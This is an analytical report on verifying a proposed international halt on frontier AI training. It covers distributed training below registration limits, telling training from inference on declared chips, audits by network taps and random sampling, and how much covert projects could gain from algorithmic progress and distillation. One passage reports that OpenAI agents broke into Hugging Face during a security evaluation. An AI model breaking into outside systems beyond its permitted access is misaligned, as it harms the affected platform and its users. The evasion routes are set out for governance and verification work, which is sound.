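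In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs distributed over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap was about the same after Covenant-72B was published three months later. Computation had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 for distributed runs, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

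Sevilla thinks distributed training networks will probably not reach the frontier this decade. He expects the exchange of data to be manageable even at frontier scale, but thinks volunteers and small companies will struggle to collect enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at a speed that would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Sevilla concludes that distributed networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

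This forecast applies to open networks. A covert project can't invite strangers to contribute chips, because inspectors could join too. A state would instead use its own hidden chips, which could far outnumber those that volunteers would provide. Sevilla's conclusion that the methods could work at frontier scale would still apply to a covert project.

### The gap in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft already prohibited secret distributed training, because it counted machines networked to work together as one cluster. But the rule was hard to enforce because owners of 16 H100s or fewer didn't have to register them. A site that small would look lawful to inspectors, and its owner could deny any connection to other sites. The draft also covered separate machines with links faster than 25 Gbit/s. MIRI chose that speed because almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and developers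 considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training. The newer methods can work with less than 0.1 Gbit/s.

In April 2026 MIRI announced that Rahman had found this gap and proposed a repair. Rahman's full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), simulates a well-funded developer willing to train for about two years, using sites that each have no more than 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbit/s connection. The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulation found at each scale, without the proposed repair. The second column accounts for the inefficiency of distribution. The last also accounts for models being smaller than ideal because each site has limited memory.

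| Comparable to | Computation after distribution losses | Sites | Cost of hardware | Single-site run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties | 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
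| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| California's reporting threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Breaking the strictest limit would be cheap, but larger runs quickly become wasteful. The $3.8 billion project costs about 120 times as much as the $31 million one, yet its model is only as good as one with about three times the computation. Rahman thinks this measure penalizes slightly undersized models too heavily, since developers often choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Correcting for this would improve the figures for the middle rows somewhat, but it can't account for a fivefold loss.

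The largest project would also need about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which a large state might be able to hide. If the same chips were in one place and ran at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they could do more than 40 times as much computation in two years. A state short of chips would therefore give up a great deal of computation by using such small sites to avoid detection.

All of these figures extrapolate beyond any training run done so far. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies. Under more cautious assumptions about passing compressed results between sites, 2,000 sites would produce about half as much useful computation. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and can keep working for two years.

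Some of the simulator's errors understate what distributed training can do. The Covenant-72B run compressed its exchanges about nine times more than the simulator originally assumed, with little loss of quality, and Rahman updated the simulator to match. The result for small violations is much more reliable than the result for large ones, because a run of 10^24 FLOP uses only about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, and two sites need far less coordination than 20.

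### Why the repair limits memory

A site that trains its own copy of a model must hold the whole model in memory, along with the other numbers that training needs. In the simulation, this takes about 14 bytes per weight, so the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s can hold a model with about 91 billion weights. A site using chips with more memory relative to their speed could hold a model with about 240 billion weights while staying within the draft's computing limit.

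If a project puts too much computation into a small model, the model trains on far more text than is efficient, and each additional batch improves it less. A larger model would make better use of the computation, and the project can train one by dividing it among several sites. But the sites then have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and compressing those results enough to send over an internet connection makes training less efficient.

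MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. Under the revised draft, owners must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, even if it is below the limit on computing speed. MIRI's April announcement estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and makes it need five times as many sites. Rahman's full study also gives the fivefold figure but estimates that the cost rises by roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit would affect few legitimate owners, since a standard server with eight H100s has only half the permitted memory.

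The announcement also says the change "closes the distributed training loophole", which is too strong. In Rahman's simulation, the cheapest arrangements for both 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP runs already fit within the new memory limit, so the limit would not make those runs harder. It mainly affects runs between those sizes. A lower limit would affect the 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP runs too, but would also require more universities and small companies to register.

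### The traces that many sites leave

MIRI argues in its announcement that a secret network would need "tens of thousands of nodes", with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would surely expose it. Most of the simulated projects are much smaller. Even with five times as many sites, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 170. A network of tens of thousands of sites seems realistic only for runs well above 10^26 FLOP, where the simulation is least reliable. Larger projects would therefore leave much more evidence.

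Purchases are probably the best evidence of a large covert network. Distributed training wastes computation, so the project has to divert more chips than it would for a single site, and inspectors who track chips could notice each diversion. It also has to buy servers and network equipment and pay for space and electricity at every location. Dividing the orders among many buyers would make each order look ordinary, but financial investigators already search for payments split to stay below reporting limits. Rahman expects purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars to be easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy.

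Repairs would expose more people to the project. At the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3, 75,000 chips would have a failure about every 40 minutes. That is more than 26,000 failures over two years, or between five and six at each of 4,706 sites. Software could handle many of them, and newer training methods can continue without a broken site, so the project might leave some machines unrepaired. But workers would still have to install the machines at every site, and any of them might reveal the project. With 34 sites and 544 chips, failures would occur only about every four days, which a small trusted team could handle.

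The risk of exposure rises steeply with the number of sites. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure during the run, independently of the others. With two sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is 0.2%. With 170 sites it is about 16%, and with 4,706 it is about 99%. Real risks would not be independent, because the same supplier or technician might serve many sites, but those shared links could also lead inspectors from one site to several more.

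Network links are more useful for finding additional sites than for finding the first one. The traffic can be less than an ordinary household connection carries, and encryption hides its content, so Rahman considers monitoring by internet providers ineffective. Once inspectors are inside a site, its machines may contain evidence of the others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because a network designed to tolerate failures can keep training after it loses a site.

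These traces are weaker evidence against a state than against a private group. A state can use its own buildings and employees, and may control the companies that sell it electricity and internet access. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private violators but only moderately effective against states, and rates the memory limit and challenge inspections as moderately effective against both.

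A state also has little reason to limit itself to 16 chips per site. Companies have commercial reasons to link large data centers and have studied how to do it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A covert project might use ten sites with 1,000 H100s each. If Epoch AI's estimate of the losses holds, such a project would waste a little over a third of its computation and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

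Ten medium-sized sites are probably a more serious threat than thousands of tiny ones. Satellite images would be much less likely to reveal ten 1.3 MW buildings than one 13 MW data center, and the project would need far fewer workers than one with 4,706 locations. It would still need more than 1.5 times as many chips as a single site doing the same work. Any site with 1,000 unregistered chips would also be a clear violation as soon as inspectors found it, whereas the owners of a very small cluster would have an excuse.

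## Prohibited work on computers that inspectors already know about

A covert project could run in a data center that inspectors already know about. Most proposed halts would let companies keep running existing models on declared chips, and MIRI points out that most of these chips can also train new models. The owner of a declared data center could train a prohibited model and tell inspectors that the chips were answering customers' questions.

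Using known computers for prohibited work could give a project much more computing power than a hidden site would. An owner with 5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google has, could misuse just 1% of them, or 50,000, and reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. But inspectors already know where these chips are and can demand access to them.

### How an inspector could tell training from inference

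Training uses more memory than inference. A chip that runs a model has to hold the weights, usually at one or two bytes each, and some working data for each conversation. Training also requires memory for a proposed change to every weight and a running record of past changes. At the 14 bytes per weight in Rahman's simulation, a model with 100 billion weights takes 1,400 gigabytes to train but 100 to 200 to run. Full memory doesn't prove that a server is training, though, because many long conversations can also fill it.

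The difference in network traffic is much larger. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) puts the capacity of the fast cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. A rack that only runs models mostly exchanges text with the outside world. Clymer estimates from Google's total usage that a rack with about 100 H100-equivalents needs around 20 kilobytes per second of incoming text, 20 million times less than those cables can carry.

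Inspectors could therefore unplug the fast cables or cap each rack at, say, 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, sending one full update of a model with 100 billion weights would take 23 days. Conventional training also needs a network that loses almost no data. APNIC's *Why your AI factory's biggest bottleneck isn't the GPU, it's the network* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis of a model like GPT-3, in which losing one data packet in a thousand wastes over 13% of the chips' useful time.

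Power use is a weaker clue. Chips in a training cluster tend to compute together and then exchange data together, so their power use rises and falls in step, while power use during inference follows customer demand. MIRI suggests that inspectors first sample ordinary jobs at a data center to learn their normal patterns. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, an AI model classified jobs as training or inference from data on power, memory, temperature and chip activity. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers it an open question how well such classifiers would work against an owner trying to fool them.

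Reinforcement learning blurs all of these differences because most of its computation is inference, so a chip doing it may look much like one that serves customers. Clymer therefore concludes that limits on communication alone may not stop prohibited training. Clymer expects stricter checks on memory, computing time or outputs to delay training by at least a year with current methods, and later added that some of these checks were probably workable.

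### From records to re-running the work

Inspectors would first need an account of how companies use every declared chip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record each job's type, its user, the model involved and the chip-hours it took. The proposal is for a slowdown rather than a full halt, and in the paper's example, research on stronger models falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction short of switching chips off requires such an account, because companies could otherwise do prohibited work on chips that nobody was monitoring. Outside auditors would check the reports.

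Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand companies' incentives to cheat. With extra measures, they expect to limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had moved most of its chips to other work, but it is a very large margin for verifying a halt. If prohibited training made up the whole 6%, an owner with 5 million H100-equivalents could use 300,000 of them and reach 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days.

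An owner might also rewrite its records before an audit. To prevent this, inspectors can require a hash of each file while the work is under way. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The owner keeps the files, so the inspectors hold none of its secrets. If they later ask for a file, they can use its fingerprint to check that it is the original.

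Cankaya's design, which MIRI published as a working draft, collects these fingerprints with network taps, which copy the data passing in and out of a group of servers. In the simplest kind, two fused strands of glass fiber split the light, and both sides can check the splitter under a microscope. A small device calculates the fingerprints, and only those leave the building. The owner also writes a list that matches the fingerprints to particular jobs. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data center, unlike security features built into chips.

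Inspectors then pick fingerprints at random, perhaps months later, and the owner brings the matching files to a sealed room inside the data center. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the owner's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the files against the fingerprints, repeats the computation and compares the result with what the owner recorded. It then determines whether the job was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only if the clusters agree.

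If the owner can't produce a file, the owner fails the audit. A result that the clusters can't reproduce is harder to interpret, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the result exactly if the owner records details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

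Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They let the owner prove cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the weights or the data. One existing system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to audit a random sample of the work on 200,000 chips. These proofs cover inference, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, so current rules based on training computation depend on what developers report.

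### Sensors, guards and the off switch

A tap records only the data that passes through it, so inspectors also need evidence of what the servers do internally. Power meters can help show whether chips are drawing more power than the recorded jobs require. Inspectors could also fill a server's spare memory with random data and require the server to return randomly chosen pieces within a strict time limit. A server that had used the space for something else would return them late or incorrectly.

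All of this equipment depends on physical security, since a tap is useless if someone can run another cable around it. Cankaya proposes that the inspecting side continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters, and which machines they touch. MIRI thinks inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering, and installing cameras almost immediately, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. This would require much more access than governments usually give foreigners, especially at data centers that do military work.

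If an owner fails or refuses an audit, inspectors can have the chips switched off. This stops all lawful work as well as any training, so governments would treat it as a last resort.

### What a random sample can show

Re-running all of a data center's work would take about as much computing as the original work. Inspectors can check a sample instead, because the strength of the result depends on how many items they check and hardly at all on how many exist. Suppose they divide the recorded work into equal slices of chip time, 1% of which are prohibited training. If they re-run 500 random slices, using a test that always recognizes a violation, the chance that they find none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

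If only 0.1% of the work is prohibited, a sample of 500 slices has a 61% chance of missing it. Inspectors would need to check about 3,000 slices for a 95% chance of catching it. Checking 500 a day for ten days would cut the chance of missing it to 0.7%.

Prohibited work may not matter if its share of a site's computing is too small for the sample to catch. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is equivalent to ten chips, which would need more than three years to reach even the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. However, an owner with 5 million H100-equivalents could reach that limit in under three days using 0.1% of them, or 5,000. Inspectors should therefore base the sample size on all the computing power an owner has, rather than on each site separately.

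The calculation works only if the records are accurate and complete. If an owner can run jobs that never appear in the records, inspectors could check 10,000 slices and find nothing, however much prohibited work there was. The taps, meters and cameras are there mainly to verify the records. An imperfect test is a smaller problem. If re-running a prohibited slice exposes it only half the time, the chance of missing all the prohibited work in the first example rises from 0.7% to about 8%.

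False alarms could be a bigger political problem. If the test wrongly flags one lawful slice in a thousand, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya points out that a cheat could blame a real violation on a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would have to decide beforehand how to investigate a failed test.

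### What works on existing hardware

Two reports from July 2025 examine how soon governments could rely on such checks. Baker and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of their six layers of verification.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
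| Network taps | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters to check the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people can lie without being caught |
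| Intelligence work | One state may be able to do it alone | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Each of the six layers, when complete, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. That may overstate the protection, because the layers aren't fully independent. For example, taps and sensors both rely on trusted clusters and secure buildings, so one security failure could disable both.

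In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Countries would have to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared data center that both sides had checked, where they could examine sensitive work without revealing it. Existing hardware is enough to verify some other agreements, such as a joint project to which countries contribute AI resources.

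According to both reports, the hardware methods need more development. Harack and colleagues sound more pessimistic about the present partly because they assume harder conditions, in which distributed training works almost as well as ordinary training, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty covers even secret military uses of AI.

The two papers seem to disagree more about spying. Harack and colleagues think one state can't reliably learn in detail what another's computers are doing, so they expect methods that need no cooperation to be of limited use here. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence work as a separate layer of verification, though they call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues are probably right about satellites, which can't distinguish a training run from a busy chatbot service. An informant or an intercepted message might reveal the difference, but a treaty can't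 guarantee either.

The inspectors' job is easier if declared chips may only run approved models, because any training on them is then a violation. The MIRI draft allows small training runs and some larger ones under supervision, so inspectors would also have to distinguish lawful from unlawful training. *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference only and allowing verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that inference-only checks could support a global pause on training, but warns against neglecting the harder technology that would let some training continue.

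### Prototypes in 2026

The TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in this field, describes its pilot system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on fingerprinting network data, analyzing power use and wiping memory.

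The startup Lucid Computing has turned racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster into a testbed for verification equipment. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the equipment's designers, although a state trying to cheat could spend far more on finding weaknesses.

The verification field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on it in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo reports that in July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

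Cankaya knows of no commercial device that fingerprints network traffic at full speed using minimal logic, preferably without software. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timed memory question sent over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Cankaya wants equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. Engineers don't yet know how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, which affects the cost of even ordinary network taps.

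A halt could still begin before this equipment is ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that governments agreeing to stop training now would probably have to close their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. The data centers could reopen once better tools were available. Closing them would be very expensive, but it would leave much less room for prohibited training on declared chips than letting them run without reliable checks.

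## What a secret project could build with the computing power it hid

The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a covert project can perform depends on how many chips it has, how fast they run and for how long. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but during training it often has to wait for data or for other chips. If it achieves 40% of its rated speed, it does 4 × 10^14 a second. Sixteen H100s running for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) would complete about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

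| Hidden H100-equivalents | Length of run | Computation | Compared with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 year | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6% |
| 10,000 | 6 months | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 63% |
| 100,000 | 6 months | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 times |
| 500,000 | 6 months | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 32 times |

Scher and colleagues assume a speed about 2.5 times as high because they count low-precision arithmetic. Using their speed would make every amount of computation in the table about 2.5 times as large.

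The last column uses 10^26 FLOP because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine to ten months, and 100,000 could do it in a month. A large state could probably hide 10,000 H100s and perhaps 100,000.

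The disclosure doesn't cover every model. In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and considered the possibility that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s more than two years.

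But a model may not need 10^26 FLOP to be dangerous. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100s could reach in under ten months.

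### Why one training run is not the whole cost

These figures are for a project that already knows how to train its model. A developer normally uses far more computing power to work that out. It tests many ideas at small scale, tests the promising ones again at larger scale, and abandons runs that go wrong. It also uses existing models to generate and grade training data.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of the difference. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of it went to serving customers, but if even a third went to research, that third would pay for more than 20.

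The operation count for a single model can also leave out computation that contributed to it. A developer may train a large model first and then use its answers to train a smaller one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes models made this way from its main estimate of algorithmic progress, because the computation in the final run may not explain how capable they are.

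How much research a covert project would have to do depends on its goal. It could match an existing model by using published or stolen methods, which would let it skip many of the failed experiments. To surpass every existing model, it would have to do new research with a small fraction of the computing power that companies use now.

### The argument that a hidden project would advance slowly

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on this disadvantage. In the branch where the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, open developers have around 200 times as many for research alone, which is about half of the world's stock in 2029.

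A simple model gives an idea of how much this would slow the project. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With equal labor and a two-hundredth of the computing power, the covert project would progress about 11 times more slowly. With only a tenth of the labor as well, it would be about 38 times slower. These estimates depend on assumed exponents, but any similar formula would put the project far behind.

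The covert project could catch up somewhat by copying the open developers' methods. Because algorithms can spread to a hidden site and computing power can't, progress in the scenario is meant to come mainly from adding monitored chips. New algorithms are also made public, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under inspection. backslashN argues that Kaplan's disclosure undermines this theory, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another participant in the discussion concluded that the pause in the scenario could not last as long as planned.

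A covert project could build something dangerous even if it were far behind. In six months, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 30 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. If the open world kept developing AI, a project 200 times smaller would be unlikely to overtake it, and the open world might use its lead to defend itself. Under the MIRI draft, frontier development would stop everywhere else, so even very slow progress could eventually put the covert project in the lead.

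### How quickly the required computation falls

Ho and colleagues measured the speed of algorithmic progress by putting 179 models on a single capability scale, based on their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the formula

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability and F is the computation used to train it. The number k measures how much capability rises with more computation, and b measures the quality of the methods.

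They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

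Most other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the halving time at six to eight months, which means a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. The author tracked the smallest amount of computation that had been enough to reach each capability level. Two ways of averaging the results gave yearly reductions by factors of 16 and about 60. After considering other evidence, the author settled on a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

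Commenters on the full post pointed out that the results for individual capability levels ranged from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 30,000, and that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. But the commenter with the most detailed criticism agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for this kind of catching up, and predicted roughly a thirteenfold drop over the following year for one capability level.

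The table shows what two years at each rate would do to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Computation needed after two years | H100s needed for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end for Ho and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues' historical trend | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,800 |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 440 |
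| 20 times | MIRI's estimate for catching up | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 |
| 50 times | High end for Ho and colleagues | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 |

After two years of progress at the central rate, a lawful run just below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 36 times the limit, with today's methods. No plausible improvement in searches for hidden chips could make up for many years of progress at that speed, so a long halt would depend heavily on the draft's research restrictions.

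### Whether that progress would continue in hiding

All of these rates come from a period when thousands of researchers worked openly with rapidly growing computing budgets. Whether a small hidden group could keep up anything like this pace depends partly on how much computing power new ideas require.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100s, based on adding up the computation used in experiments in the papers that introduced 36 of them. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop. A single H100 could repeat those experiments in little more than a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing these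 can still require many chips, but only briefly.

MIRI infers from Barnett's data that the chip controls in its draft would, alone, block only about a third of such innovations. But the data leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount required also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A state's covert project could supply this much, but a few academics with 8 chips could not. Researchers with fewer chips might learn to use them more efficiently, so the trend may overstate what they would need.

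*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that a computing limit would slow research. Earlier work had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Even when they included improvements from other papers, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

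They found that the largest improvements become more valuable as models grow. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. They extrapolated that its advantage reached several hundredfold at the computing budgets of 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

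A small group with few chips can find an important method. The Transformer's inventors found it on one machine with eight chips from 2016, and it was already much better than an LSTM at that scale. But such a group may fail to recognize the best ideas if they look only modestly useful in small tests, and it may have to guess which of several promising methods will keep working in larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings also suggest that some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which made existing methods more valuable. A project with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the progress. But their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for modern budgets are extrapolated from much smaller models. The figures also leave out most progress since 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

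Anthropic's recent progress is the best evidence that a secret project could keep advancing with the computing power it hid. Kaplan's disclosure shows that Anthropic advanced the frontier with some runs below 10^26 FLOP, and 凤凰网 reports that McCandlish credits algorithms for many of the recent gains. This suggests that capability can rise without much larger final runs. But Anthropic's total spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, so its record doesn't show that capability can rise without a growing research budget.

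A covert project would therefore probably reduce the computation it needs by much less than sixfold a year, unless methods kept leaking to it from outside. At a tenth of the historical speed, two years of progress would reduce the required computation by about 30%, compared with 97% at full speed.

Inspectors could also make large tests of new methods harder. MIRI proposes that they check the code for training runs above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips against a list of approved techniques. A covert team could still invent methods on a small cluster but would need hidden chips to test them at scale.

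### Starting from models that already exist

A covert project doesn't need to train a model from scratch, because it can download the weights of a strong public one. The best public-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so if a halt began now, every covert project could start fairly close to the public frontier. A state that stole a company's weights might start with an even stronger, unreleased model.

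Improving an existing model can take much less computation than building it did. The MIRI draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, too few to require registration under the draft, would reach that limit in about six months.

A project could also use a stronger model to improve its own without having the stronger model's weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how developers can also use the stronger model to clean training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models.

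According to CNAS, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude without permission. An outside researcher estimated that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1's entire set of worked training examples had an estimated 6.4 billion. At six operations per weight for each token, training a model with 80 billion weights on 6.4 billion tokens would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about six days.

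Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copied answers helped. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model with and without them, and that outsiders lack the necessary data. Its conclusion that distillation works rests mainly on the effort companies put into it, along with remarks by Chinese engineers and a few small measurements. This is reasonable evidence that distillation is useful, but it doesn't show how much computation was saved.

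Distillation would remain possible during any halt that let companies keep serving their models. Providers could watch for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, though one network reportedly used more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. A project that used a downloaded model as the teacher would create no account activity for providers to detect.

Copying is much better for catching up than for getting ahead. A student model can acquire its teacher's knowledge, and good grading might help it go somewhat further, but the largest gains come when someone else releases a stronger teacher, which nobody would do during an effective halt. Inspectors could therefore use the very fast catch-up rates that MIRI found to estimate how little computing power a project would need to reproduce the best models from before the halt. The rates would be much less useful for estimating how soon the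 project could build superintelligence.

### When AI systems do the research

A covert project could also use a copied model to do the work of researchers. If the model can design and run experiments, the project needs fewer scarce experts, which leaves fewer people who might reveal it.

AI systems already do a substantial part of this work at the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

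How much of the acceleration came from AI is uncertain. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate as 80%, but argues that Anthropic would also have given its more productive researchers more chips for experiments. Accounting for those chips reduces AI's share to less than half. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but says that automation's effect on the speed of AI development is less well understood.

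If experiments remain important, using AI systems to do research would worsen a covert project's shortage of chips, because those systems would run on the same hardware as the experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a project that uses its chips for both labor and experiments progresses in proportion to its total chips. With a two-hundredth of the open world's research computing, it would progress 200 times more slowly, compared with 11 times more slowly if both sides had equal human labor.

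Automating research leaves a covert project further behind open developers that also use AI. This would be little comfort during a halt, because the open developers would have stopped. Automation could still let a covert project that lacked experts do research it otherwise couldn't.

### Why the date of a halt matters

A later halt would leave covert projects with stronger downloadable models and better published methods. If AI development became six times more efficient each year, delaying the halt by two years would let 10,000 hidden H100s do what 360,000 could do today.

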